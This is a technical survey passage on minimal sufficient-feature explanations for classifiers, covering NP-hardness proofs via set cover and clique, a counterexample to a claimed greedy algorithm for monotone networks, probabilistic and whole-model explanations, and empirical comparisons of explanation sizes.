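*Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks, 2022) proves that deciding whether an explanation of at most k features exists is NP-complete for monotone networks with step activations, where each activation outputs either 0 or 1. The proof translates the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element, into this one.

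Suppose an office needs staff who can between them speak six languages:

- Ana speaks Arabic, Bengali and Czech
- Ben speaks Dutch, English and French
- Chloe speaks Arabic and Dutch
- Dev speaks Bengali and English
- Eva speaks Czech and French

The classifier has one binary feature per person, which is 1 if that person is at work. The first layer has one unit per language, which outputs 1 if anyone at work speaks that language. The second layer outputs 1 if all six of those units output 1. Every weight is 0 or 1, so the network is monotone.

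When all five people are at work, the output is 1. A set of people is sufficient exactly when they cover every language with everyone else at home, so the sufficient sets are the set covers. The smallest sufficient set is Ana and Ben. Chloe, Dev and Eva form a subset-minimal explanation that is one person larger, and deletion returns it if it tries sending Ana and Ben home first. The construction works for any list of sets, so a fast method for finding smallest explanations would also solve set cover quickly.

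Monotonicity still helps a good deal, because we can check a proposed explanation by setting all the other features to their worst values and running the network once. This lowers the complexity of finding a cardinality-minimal explanation from Σ₂ᵖ for general networks to NP. The gap between subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal explanations is the same as for decision trees.

### Why continuous activations don't help

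El Harzli and colleagues also claim that the difficulty disappears if the activation functions are continuous, never decrease and are differentiable almost everywhere, as ReLU and sigmoid are. For a decision of 1, their greedy algorithm sets every feature to its lowest value, then raises each feature alone to its value in x and records the score. It then restores the features in order from highest score to lowest until the decision returns to 1.

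The claim is false, and four features are enough to refute it. Take the classifier

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1·x3 + 0.1·x4 ≥ 0.5

with every feature at 1. All its weights are non-negative, so it meets the theorem's conditions. The set {1,2} is sufficient, because the first term is then 1 whatever the other features are. With all features at 0, however, raising feature 1 or feature 2 alone leaves the score at 0, while raising feature 3 or 4 alone brings it to 0.1. The algorithm therefore starts with 3 and 4.

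| Features restored | Score | At least 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | 0.1 | no |
| {3,4} | 0.2 | no |
| {1,3,4} | 0.2 | no |
| {1,2,3,4} | 1.2 | yes |

It returns all four features, twice as many as necessary. The result is not even subset-minimal, since we can remove 3 and 4.

A different greedy order, starting from x and freeing the least damaging features first, would have solved this example by finding {1,2}. But no choice of order can make the theorem hold, because the problem remains NP-hard with ReLU activations. The proof is another reduction from the clique problem.

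Each binary feature records whether a person is present, and the score is the sum of ReLU(x_u + x_v − 1) over all pairs u and v who know each other. Each term is 1 if both people are present and 0 otherwise, so the score counts the acquainted pairs who are present. The threshold is k(k − 1)/2, the number of pairs among k people. If everyone is present and the score reaches the threshold, an explanation with at most k features is a group of at most k people that contains k(k − 1)/2 acquainted pairs, which is possible only if the group is k people who all know one another.

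In the party from the previous section, A, B and C all know one another and D knows only C. For k = 3, the threshold is three acquainted pairs. The full party has four such pairs and {A,B,C} alone has three, so {A,B,C} is a sufficient set of three features. If A and C were strangers, only three pairs would remain (A–B, B–C and C–D). Keeping all three would require all four people, so no explanation with three features would exist. A polynomial-time algorithm for smallest explanations of monotone ReLU networks would therefore find cliques in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

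With everyone absent instead, the same score shows that smallest contrastive explanations are NP-hard too. The paper claims polynomial time for those as well.

The paper's set cover proof leads to the same conclusion. The paper's definition of a permitted activation includes the ramp min(1, max(0, z)), which is continuous and never decreases. On whole numbers, the ramp gives the same values as the step in the first layer of the language network. If we replace those steps with ramps and compare the sum of the six units with the threshold 6, the classifier, its explanations and the hardness do not change.

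The mistake is in the paper's first lemma. It states that the slope of the score with respect to feature i has the form

Bᵢ × G(x),

where G is the same function for every feature and Bᵢ doesn't depend on x. The ratio between two features' slopes would then be the same at every input, and a ranking of the features that is right in one place would be right everywhere. This is true for a network with a single layer, which is a linear function inside one activation, and there the algorithm amounts to the sorting that already works for linear classifiers.

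The proof then adds layers by induction. Each hidden unit j has its own coefficient Bᵢʲ for feature i, but the proof sets Bᵢ = Bᵢʲ, as if all the hidden units shared the same one. They don't in the four-feature example, where one hidden unit responds only to features 1 and 2, and the rest of the score depends only on features 3 and 4. The slopes are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1 when all features are 0, and 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1 when all are 1. Feature 1 goes from having no influence to having ten times as much as feature 3, which is impossible if the lemma holds.

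The conference's entry for *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) shows no correction, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* cites the 2023 paper and describes minimality for monotone networks as still challenging, but does not mention the error.

El Harzli and colleagues tested their algorithm on a dataset of loans, where its explanations had 27.6 of the 28 features on average. These explanations are sufficient, because the algorithm stops only when the decision holds with all the other features at their worst values. But 27.6 is only an upper limit on the average size of the smallest explanations. One pass of deletion over each result would at least make it subset-minimal. This would take one more run of the network per feature.

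## Explanations that hold with high probability or for the whole model

The sufficient sets discussed so far preserve one decision for every possible value of the other features. Researchers have relaxed this guarantee by requiring only that the decision stay the same with high probability, but even subset-minimal explanations can then be hard to find. They have also extended the absolute guarantee to the whole model by requiring one set of features to be sufficient for every decision the model makes. In that case, subset-minimal and smallest explanations are the same.

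### Why accept less than certainty

A set S is δ-sufficient for x if

Pr[f(x_S; z) = f(x)] ≥ δ,

where z is a random input. Unless the text says otherwise, each free feature takes the values 0 and 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Setting δ = 1 gives ordinary sufficiency.

The main reason to relax the guarantee is to get smaller explanations. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a linear classifier with 1,000 binary features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. When every feature is 1, an ordinary sufficient set needs the first feature and 250 of the others, 251 in total. But if we fix only the first feature and choose the others at random, about 500 of them will be 1, and the decision changes only if fewer than 250 are. The first feature alone is therefore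 δ-sufficient for δ = 0.999999.

Explanations of real models can also become much shorter. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares ordinary explanations of random forests with δ-sufficient sets for δ = 0.95. The average size fell from 12.3 features to 3.2 on a German credit dataset, but only from 6.8 to 6.4 on a parity dataset. The small reduction for parity is expected, because odd and even are equally likely when any feature is unknown. For a small neural network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from eights, explanations shrank from 29 pixels to 10 at δ = 0.99, but the time per explanation rose from half a second to almost six minutes.

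Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, even for linear models, an arbitrarily small increase in the required probability δ can multiply the size of the smallest δ-sufficient set by almost the square root of the number of features. A set that nearly meets the required probability may therefore be far smaller than any set that meets it.

### Fixing more features can lower the probability

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a decision tree with three binary features for which upward closure fails. The tree outputs 0 when exactly two features are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. The instance is (1,1,1), for which the tree outputs 1.

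| Features held at 1 | Probability that the decision stays 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| any one | 1/2 |
| any two | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

Under an absolute guarantee, fixing a feature only removes inputs that might have changed the decision, but under a probabilistic guarantee it also removes inputs that would have preserved it. For example, fixing feature 1 at 1 removes the four inputs where it is 0, three of which have decision 1.

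Suppose δ = 5/8. The full set is δ-sufficient, but dropping any single feature lowers the probability to 1/2, so deletion stops at three features. None are needed, because the empty set is also δ-sufficient. The proof that one pass is enough relied on upward closure, which fails here.

A stricter δ does not prevent this. Suppose a classifier has n binary features and outputs 0 when exactly one of them is 0, and 1 otherwise. If all features are 1 and we free k of them, the decision stays the same with probability 1 − k/2ᵏ. With 20 features, freeing one lowers the probability to 1/2, but freeing all 20 raises it to 0.99998. For δ = 0.9999, deletion therefore returns all 20 features, although the empty set qualifies.

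### Why subset-minimal sets become hard to find

For a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a given set is δ-sufficient. If a leaf's path agrees with the fixed values, a random input reaches that leaf with probability 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of free features on the path. We add up these probabilities for the leaves with the right label and compare the sum with δ.

Finding a subset-minimal set becomes hard. Without upward closure, we can't confirm that a set is subset-minimal by removing one feature at a time. We may have to check all its subsets, and a set of 30 features has more than a billion. Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal δ-sufficient sets for decision trees unless P = NP. Finding a smallest δ-sufficient set is also NP-hard for every fixed δ. Decision trees had the clearest gap in difficulty between the two kinds of minimality,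 but that gap disappears here because finding a subset-minimal set is now hard too.

The proof starts from the clique problem and uses an intermediate problem about a list of logical clauses. Each clause is an OR of at most two variables or negated variables, and every variable starts fixed at 1. The problem is to decide whether some of the variables can take random values instead without lowering the expected number of true clauses.

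Releasing variables one by one can give the wrong answer. The clause (a OR NOT b) is true when both variables are 1. If we release a alone, the clause is true half the time. If we also release b, it is true three quarters of the time, which makes up for part of the loss. We can choose the gains and losses for individual variables and for pairs by combining and repeating such clauses.

Take the party from the earlier sections, where A, B and C all know one another and D knows only C. Give each person a variable, and choose the clauses so that the expected number of true clauses changes as follows:

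- it falls by 1 for each person we release
- it rises by 1 for each pair of acquaintances among them
- it falls by 10 for each pair of strangers among them

Releasing A, B and C loses 3 and gains 3, so there is no net loss. Releasing one person or two acquaintances gives a net loss of 1, and releasing any group with a pair of strangers gives a larger one. We can therefore release a group without a net loss exactly when three people all know one another. For other group sizes, only the amounts need to change.

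A decision tree can represent this problem by first testing extra features to pick a clause at random, then testing whether that clause is true. The probability that the tree outputs 1 is the expected number of true clauses divided by the number of clauses. If δ is this probability when every person's variable is 1, the set of all these variables is subset-minimal exactly when we cannot release any group without loss. An explanation could also fix the extra features that pick the clause, so Arenas and colleagues need a more elaborate construction.

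In the proof, δ depends on the formula, so the result does not settle whether subset-minimal sets are hard to find for a fixed δ such as 0.95. Arenas and colleagues leave that question open.

Approximation does not help much either. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kozachinskiy, which implies that any polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees can return sets almost n times larger than necessary, even if it is allowed to miss δ by a small amount. This assumes that no algorithm solves SAT in only slightly more than polynomial time.

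For more expressive models, even checking whether a set is δ-sufficient is hard, because it requires counting the inputs that preserve the decision. Wäldchen and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for classifiers written as logical formulas, deciding whether a δ-sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. NP^PP is NP with an oracle for such counting questions, and it contains Σ₂ᵖ.

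### Locally minimal sets

In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) propose local minimality. A δ-sufficient set is locally minimal if removing any single feature makes it no longer δ-sufficient. This is equivalent to subset-minimality for ordinary sufficient sets, but weaker when δ < 1. In the three-feature tree, the full set is locally minimal at δ = 5/8 but not subset-minimal, because the empty set is also δ-sufficient.

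A locally minimal set still preserves the decision with probability at least δ, and it always contains a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set. But removing two or more features together may leave a set that is also δ-sufficient. A locally minimal set can also be much larger than the smallest δ-sufficient set, as the 20-feature example shows.

Izza and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees that makes one deletion pass over the features. One pass is not always enough, even for local minimality, which requires that no single feature can be removed. For example, consider x1 OR x2 at (1,0), with uniformly distributed inputs and δ = 3/4. If the algorithm tries feature 1 first, it keeps it, because fixing only x2 = 0 preserves the prediction with probability 1/2. It then removes feature 2, because fixing x1 = 1 guarantees the prediction. Feature 1 could now be removed as well,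 since the prediction holds with probability 3/4 when no features are fixed, but the pass has already ended.

| Set tested | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {2} | 1/2 | keep 1 |
| {1} | 1 | drop 2 |

The pass returns {1}, but the empty set has probability 3/4, so we could have dropped feature 1 too. Feature 1 was necessary only while feature 2 was fixed at 0. To fix this, we restart the pass after every removal and stop when no single feature can be removed. This takes at most n(n + 1)/2 checks instead of n, which is still polynomial.

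Local minimality is weaker than subset-minimality but has worked well in practice. The 2023 paper reports that 99.8% of the locally minimal sets found earlier for decision trees were also subset-minimal. In its tests on eight datasets with δ = 0.9, the average sizes of locally minimal and smallest sets differed by at most 0.2 features. On a dataset of letters, both averaged 7.7 features, but finding a smallest set took 16 seconds and finding a locally minimal one took a quarter of a second.

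For forests, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva estimate the probabilities by sampling. Each check needs about 18,400 random inputs to be within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. Sampling error weakens the guarantee further, because we can say only that the set is probably δ-sufficient to within 0.01. The algorithm may also keep a feature it could have dropped if an estimate falls just below δ.

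### Where subset-minimal sets remain easy

For monotone classifiers, every locally minimal δ-sufficient set is also subset-minimal, even though upward closure can fail. Suppose the decision is 1. Fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the probability of this decision, and fixing one at 0 never raises it. A locally minimal set therefore contains no feature with value 0, since the set would stay δ-sufficient without it. All its features have value 1, and upward closure holds for such features. If some proper subset were δ-sufficient, we could add features back until only one was missing, and the result would still be δ-sufficient, which contradicts local minimality.

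Arenas and colleagues use this property to find subset-minimal δ-sufficient sets in polynomial time for monotone decision trees and any other monotone model whose positive inputs we can count quickly. Deleting the features with value 0 first also avoids the difficulty in x1 OR x2. For δ < 1, it is an open question whether smallest δ-sufficient sets are hard to find for monotone trees.

Subercaseaux and colleagues extend the argument to linear models, where a feature's weight and value together determine whether fixing it helps or harms. Computing the exact probability for a linear model is hard, so finding the exact size of a smallest δ-sufficient set is hard too. But if a small error in δ is acceptable, sorting works again. Their algorithm picks a random target close to δ, ranks the features by how much each supports the decision, and uses sampling and binary search to find how many of the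 top features it must fix. With high probability, the result is a smallest set for the chosen target. Because the target is random, it is unlikely to be too close to one of the true probabilities for sampling to distinguish them.

Explanations are also easy to find for decision trees whose branches share few features. A tree's split number is the largest number of features that the subtree rooted at any one node shares with the rest of the tree. If the split number is at most a constant c, an algorithm can find a smallest δ-sufficient set, which is also subset-minimal, by working up from the leaves. At each node, it records the highest probability achievable for each number of fixed features and each choice of which shared features to fix. There are at most 2ᶜ such choices per node, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time. The result includes δ = 1, so ordinary smallest explanations are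 easy to find for these trees too.

### One set for every decision

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, ask which features determine all of a model's decisions. A set S is sufficient for the whole model if it is sufficient for every input x:

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every x and z in F.

Any two inputs that agree on S get the same decision. The paper proves that only one subset-minimal set of this kind exists, so it is also the smallest.

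To see why, suppose S and T are both sufficient for the whole model, and let x and z be two inputs that agree on the features S and T share. Changing every feature of x outside S to its value in z leaves the decision the same, because S is sufficient. Then changing the remaining features outside T to their values in z also leaves it the same, because T is sufficient. The result is z, so x and z get the same decision, and the shared features are sufficient by themselves. If S and T were different subset-minimal sets, the shared features would be a smaller sufficient set inside at least one of them, contradicting its minimality.

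This set contains exactly the features that can flip the decision on their own for at least one input. Deletion finds it with one check per feature, whatever order the features are tried in. In the running example, x1 OR (x2 AND x3), the set contains all three features, because each can flip the decision for some input. An explanation with an absolute guarantee for the whole model can leave out only features that never affect the decision, so it may be little shorter than the full list.

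The proof works only if features can vary independently, because the intermediate input between x and z must be possible. Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's age, but the form also asks for the date of birth and the date of application, which together determine age. If we consider only consistent forms, {age} is sufficient for the whole model, and so is {date of birth, date of application}. Both sets are subset-minimal, but the second is twice as large.

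Uniqueness changes which models are easy to explain. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether an explanation with at most k features exists.

| Model | One decision | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Linear classifier | polynomial | coNP-complete |

For a decision tree, we can check a set of features by confirming that the paths to any two leaves with different labels disagree on some feature in the set. For a network, one verification query per feature is enough, because there is now only one subset-minimal set.

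Linear classifiers become harder because a feature with a small weight matters only if the other features can bring the total close enough to the threshold. Suppose the weights are 15, 10, 6 and 1. If the threshold is 22, the last feature matters, because 15 + 6 = 21 and adding 1 reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 20, it does not matter, because no combination of the other three weights adds up to 19. Deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

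### Averaging over all decisions

*Unifying Formal Explanations* combines the two changes. Bassan and colleagues draw a random input x, keep its values for the features in S, resample the other features, and ask how likely the decision is to stay the same. S is δ-sufficient for the whole model if this probability, averaged over all x, is at least δ.

Upward closure then holds again, for any distribution of inputs. Sort the inputs into groups that agree on S. If a share p of a group has decision 1 and the rest have decision 0, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another binary feature splits the group into two parts. If the parts contain shares a and b of the group, and p and q are now their own shares with decision 1, the probability of agreement rises by

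2ab(p − q)²,

which is never negative. In the three-feature tree, fixing one feature lowers the probability at (1,1,1) but raises the average.

| Features fixed | Probability at (1,1,1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 17/32 |
| any one | 1/2 | 18/32 |
| any two | 1/2 | 20/32 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal set again. Bassan and colleagues prove that it takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If the inputs come from a fixed table of data, it also takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including neural networks, because we only have to run the model once per row and then count.

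But the subset-minimal set is no longer unique. Some models have exponentially many, and their sizes can differ. In the running example, {1} has an average of 13/16 and {2,3} has 5/8, while {2} and {3} have 9/16 each. At δ = 5/8, both {1} and {2,3} are subset-minimal, so deletion may still return the larger one.

The average can also hide failures. If a model approves 99.5% of applicants, the empty set has an average of 0.99, because two random applicants almost always get the same decision. But for a refused applicant, the empty set preserves the decision only 0.5% of the time. A table in which every row has a different application number causes another problem. Fixing that number leaves only one row in each group, so the average is 1 even if the model ignores application numbers.

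Bassan and colleagues approximate the smallest sets with a greedy algorithm that starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that raises the average most. If the features are independent, the average is supermodular, meaning that adding a feature raises it more when more features are already fixed. In this case, they prove a bound on how far the algorithm's result can be from the smallest size. The bound depends on how much the features interact in their effect on the average, and it is constant for a fixed table. If a decision depends on whether features 1 and 2 differ, neither raises the average alone, and the algorithm may add many irrelevant features before it picks either.

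The theorem for networks and tree ensembles assumes a fixed table with independent features, which is very restrictive. If the features are independent, the table must contain every combination of their values. A table with 1,000 rows can then have at most nine features that vary, and trying all 512 subsets would find a smallest set exactly. Ordinary tables have dependent features, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

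Single decisions remain hard even when the free features come from a table. The party gives a direct proof. Let x be the input where all four people have the value 1, with decision 1, and let δ = 1/2. The table contains x once, along with these rows:

- for each person, two rows with decision 0 where only that person has the value 0
- for each pair of acquaintances, two rows with decision 1 where only those two have the value 0
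- for each pair of strangers, twenty rows with decision 0 where only those two have the value 0

If we free A, B and C, seven of the 13 matching rows have decision 1, which is enough. If we free one person, only one of three matching rows has decision 1, and if we free two acquaintances, only three of seven do. Any group with strangers does worse. So we can drop features from the full set only because A, B and C all know one another, and an algorithm that finds subset-minimal sets would again solve the clique problem.

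Bassan and colleagues also state that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest set for a single decision within any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the table has only one row. This can't be true if the free features also come from that row, because then there is nothing to search for. The claim holds for networks if the free features can take any value and δ = 1. An algorithm with a bounded factor would have to return the empty set whenever that set is sufficient, so it would detect constant networks, which is coNP-hard.

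## How much larger subset-minimal explanations are in practice

A subset-minimal explanation can be arbitrarily many times larger than a smallest one. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND … AND xn), with every feature at 1, the two subset-minimal explanations have 1 and n − 1 features, a ratio of n − 1. This is the largest ratio possible with n features, because a subset-minimal explanation can't contain a smaller one and so must leave out at least one feature.

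Deletion returns the larger explanation here only if it tries to delete feature 1 first. With 100 features in random order, this happens on average in one run out of 100, and the average explanation has just under two features.

For other classifiers, almost no deletion order leads to the smallest explanation. In the earlier example with 110 features, where 10 particular features or any 50 of the other 100 are sufficient, only about one random order in 750 does. The size of the explanation that deletion finds therefore depends on both the classifier and the order, and we have to measure it.

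Approximating the smallest explanation size is also hard in the worst case. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that, for ReLU networks, coming within a factor of n^(1/2 − c) of the smallest size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for any constant c above 0.

### Small neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues introduced both kinds of explanation for neural networks in 2018 and compared their sizes. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features each. They allowed 1,800 seconds per dataset to explain all of its decisions. Deletion finished on all 12 datasets, and the hitting set search for smallest explanations finished on nine. The table gives averages per decision for those nine, from the only one of their two solvers that completed them all.

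| Dataset | Features | Subset-minimal size | Time | Smallest size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 s | 3.46 | 0.25 s |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 s | 9.39 | 2.89 s |
| glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 0.15 s | 4.51 | 0.74 s |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 0.15 s | 7.09 | 1.01 s |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 0.07 s | 6.44 | 0.67 s |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 s | 7.89 | 5.14 s |
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 s | 4.86 | 0.41 s |
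| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 0.34 s | 8.92 | 2.03 s |
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 0.15 s | 7.68 | 0.29 s |

On average, the subset-minimal explanations were between 2% (glass) and 32% (voting) larger than the smallest ones. The difference can be greater for a single decision. On hepatitis, deletion always returned at least six features, but at least one decision had a smallest explanation with four, so deletion's explanation for that decision was at least 50% larger than necessary.

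The paper's overall averages overstate the difference in size. Subset-minimal explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average and the smallest explanations 52.6%, but the first average covers all 12 datasets and the second only nine. On those nine, subset-minimal explanations contained 58.2%.

Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that subset-minimal explanations are "usually just a bit larger" than the smallest ones and questioned whether finding the smallest is worth the extra time. Their results support this for small tabular problems. But the search did not finish on three datasets, and two of those had 25 and 32 features, more than any dataset in the table, so their explanations could differ more in size. The time limit was only about 3 to 11 seconds per decision, so a longer search might have succeeded.

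On networks trained to tell two MNIST digits apart, deletion took about 53 seconds and kept about 64% of the 784 pixels. The search for a smallest explanation did not finish for any image within an hour, so the sizes of the two explanations could not be compared.

### Additive and linear models

In additive models, sorting the features leads to a cardinality-minimal explanation, which can take less time to find than a subset-minimal one even though its guarantee is stronger. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* compares its algorithm with deletion that tries features in dataset order and deletion that tries the least sensitive features first. Each entry gives the average explanation size and running time.

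| Dataset | Features | Smallest | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 4.00 in 36 s | 16.58 in 635 s | 16.27 in 637 s |
| CREDIT | 20 | 3.76 in 133 s | 12.42 in 474 s | 3.82 in 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 23 | 5.59 in 318 s | 15.60 in 146 s | 9.45 in 250 s |

The search for a smallest explanation was faster than both deletion runs on the first two datasets and slower than both on the third.

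Some of the size differences are probably overstated. The experiments had a limit of 600 seconds, and deletion on Breast Cancer took longer than that on average. Many of those runs probably stopped before testing every feature, so the 16 features are those left when time ran out, not a subset-minimal explanation. Some of the CREDIT runs may have ended the same way.

On CREDIT, deleting features in the listed order returned 3.3 times as many features as necessary, while deleting them in the sensitivity order returned less than 2% too many. On FICO HELOC, the sensitivity order still returned 69% too many. Deleting features in the exact order of damage would have found a smallest explanation there, so the excess must come from errors in the sensitivity ranking or from unfinished runs.

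Explanation size also depends on the radius ε, which limits how far the free features may move. On CREDIT, the smallest explanations averaged 1.79 features at ε = 0.1 and 3.76 at ε = 0.5. A subset-minimal explanation at a small radius can therefore have fewer features than a smallest explanation at a larger radius, so we should compare sizes only at the same radius.

Fernandes and Rocha measured the sizes of subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal explanations for linear classifiers that can abstain when the score falls between two thresholds. The table shows results for five of their ten datasets, only for decisions where the classifier did not abstain.

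| Dataset | Features | Smallest | Subset-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Spambase | 57 | 28.20 | 30.19 |
| Sonar | 60 | 42.33 | 52.44 |
| Credit Card | 29 | 15.76 | 20.33 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 784 | 253.2 | 361.3 |

The difference in size ranges from 0 to 43%. It comes entirely from the order in which the older method tries the features, because deleting them in order of damage would find a smallest explanation for each of these decisions. On MNIST, sorting the features this way took 0.02 seconds per image, while the older method, which solves an optimisation problem for every pixel, took 68 seconds.

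When the classifier abstains, an explanation has to keep the score between the two thresholds, and sorting no longer works. The differences in size were similar on some datasets (39.3 features against 48.8 on Sonar) and smaller on MNIST (533 against 573), although the MNIST figures come from only three images. For abstentions on a heart disease dataset, the supposedly smallest explanations averaged 6.84 features and the subset-minimal ones 6.61, which is impossible if both programs worked correctly on the same decisions. At least one of the programs seems to have made mistakes, but the discrepancy is about nine features over 38 abstentions, so it hardly affects the overall comparison.

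An explanation can also be too small to be sufficient. Once we know the size of a smallest explanation, we can reject any set with fewer features without checking it. On Spambase, the sampling method Anchors returned 1.24 features on average, compared with 28.2 for the smallest explanations. Anchors accepts a rule if it holds for at least 95% of its samples, so when nearly all inputs belong to one class, a rule with no features can pass. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* reports a similar test that replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. On CREDIT, this reduced the average size from 3.76 features to 2.67, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of these sets as sufficient.

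### Larger networks

For larger image classifiers, we can find a lower bound on how much larger a subset-minimal explanation is than the smallest one without computing the smallest. Suppose two searches return subset-minimal explanations of 160 and 114 pixels for the same decision. The smallest explanation has at most 114 pixels, so the 160-pixel explanation is at least 1.4 times as large as the smallest.

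Boumazouza and colleagues ran two such searches on four networks. One used VeriX+ alone, and the other used their own method, FAME, with VeriX+ as a final step. The last column shows the larger average divided by the smaller one.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 | 224.4 | 1.25 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 | 113.5 | 1.41 |
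| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 | 332.7 | 1.06 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 | 322.4 | 1.05 |

Each ratio is a lower limit on how far the larger explanations exceed the smallest possible ones on average, and both methods may produce explanations far from the smallest size. The third row is the least reliable because, for that network, the paper reports an average of 243 features after FAME's first round and 333 after all the rounds, although later rounds can only remove features.

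The average ratios that Bassan and Katz found with their lower bounds, 1.61 on MNIST and 1.19 on Fashion-MNIST, are upper bounds on how much larger the subset-minimal explanations are than cardinality-minimal ones. The true ratios may be lower, partly because deletion did not always finish within the hour, so some explanations may still have contained unnecessary pixels.

We can't combine the two studies' results into one range. Bassan and Katz used networks with only 40 hidden neurons and let the free pixels take any value, whereas Boumazouza and colleagues allowed only small changes to each pixel. Neither study rules out a much larger difference on other networks.

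### Cheap ways to narrow the difference

A better deletion order takes the least extra computation, because it adds only the time needed to rank the features. Ignatiev and colleagues' program tried deleting pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right and kept the bottom part of each digit. They suggested starting with the pixels furthest from the centre, or with the dark ones. Bassan and Katz ranked pixels by their scores from LIME, the sampling tool, and deleted the least important first. The orders in VeriX and VeriX+, which measure or bound the effect of each pixel, have worked best on networks, shrinking explanations by more than a third in some tests.

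All these orders rank features one at a time, so they can miss combinations. In the example with 110 features, freeing any single feature leaves the decision unchanged, so ranking features by whether each can flip the decision alone would tie all 110, although 10 of them form the smallest explanation.

The next option is to run deletion several times in different orders and keep the shortest result. If a random order finds a smallest explanation with probability p, then k independent runs find one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1/10, 22 runs give a 90% chance. In the example with 110 features, p is about 1/750, and a 50% chance takes more than 500 runs. Repetition therefore helps if good orders are fairly common, but needs a ranking to start from if they are not.

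Later runs need not cost as much as the first:

- If an earlier check found an input that changes the decision, every set that leaves all of that input's changed features free is insufficient.
- If an earlier run found a sufficient set, every set that contains it is sufficient too.
- Once a run has been forced to keep as many features as the shortest explanation so far, it can't improve on it and can stop.

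The first two rules answer some checks without calling the verifier, and the third cuts off runs that have no chance of success.

Lower bounds from contrastive explanations can show when to stop looking for a smaller explanation, which repeated runs can't. Suppose three runs return explanations with 12, 9 and 10 features. If changing any one of six features can flip the decision, and changing both features in either of two separate pairs of other features can also flip it, the lower bound is eight. The nine-feature explanation is then at most one feature too large. A third separate pair would raise the bound to nine and prove that no explanation is smaller.

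Testing a single feature takes one query, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and 306,936 pairs of pixels. In Bassan and Katz's tests, the lower bound rose steeply while the program tested single pixels and more slowly once it reached pairs.

Bassan and Katz also used the results of these queries to skip checks during deletion. With this and two other shortcuts, their explanations after an hour were 9.7% smaller than those from ordinary deletion with the same LIME ranking, because their method processed more pixels in that time.

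### Whether shorter explanations help readers

Ignatiev and colleagues, Fernandes and Rocha, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* all favor small explanations on the grounds that people find them easier to understand or more informative, but none of them tested this on readers.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, did test it, for a different kind of explanation. A rationale consists of the words in a text that a language model bases its decision on. They built a model that selects a specified share of the words and classifies the text from those words alone. For each of 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly, they produced rationales containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the review.

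Participants saw only the selected words and had to guess whether the full review was positive or negative. Other participants saw randomly chosen words of the same total length, because people are likely to do better when they see more words. No participant saw the same review twice, so nobody could combine several rationales from the same review. The 110 participants completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

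With rationales containing 10% of the words, participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for random words. Longer rationales did better than random words. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many reviews of a class participants found with how often they were right when they chose that class.

| Share of words shown | Negative reviews, rationale | Negative, random | Positive reviews, rationale | Positive, random |
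|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The benefit levelled off at about 40% of the text, more than the 10% to 30% extracted in most earlier work on these reviews. Shen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference at 10%, but they compared which labels participants chose, not how often those labels were correct. The result shows that the shortest rationales did no better than random words and is weak evidence that they did worse.

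One of their examples suggests why very short rationales fail. A model may pick out "life-affirming" and leave out the "not" before it. The word is enough for the model to reach its decision, but a reader would think the reviewer meant the opposite.

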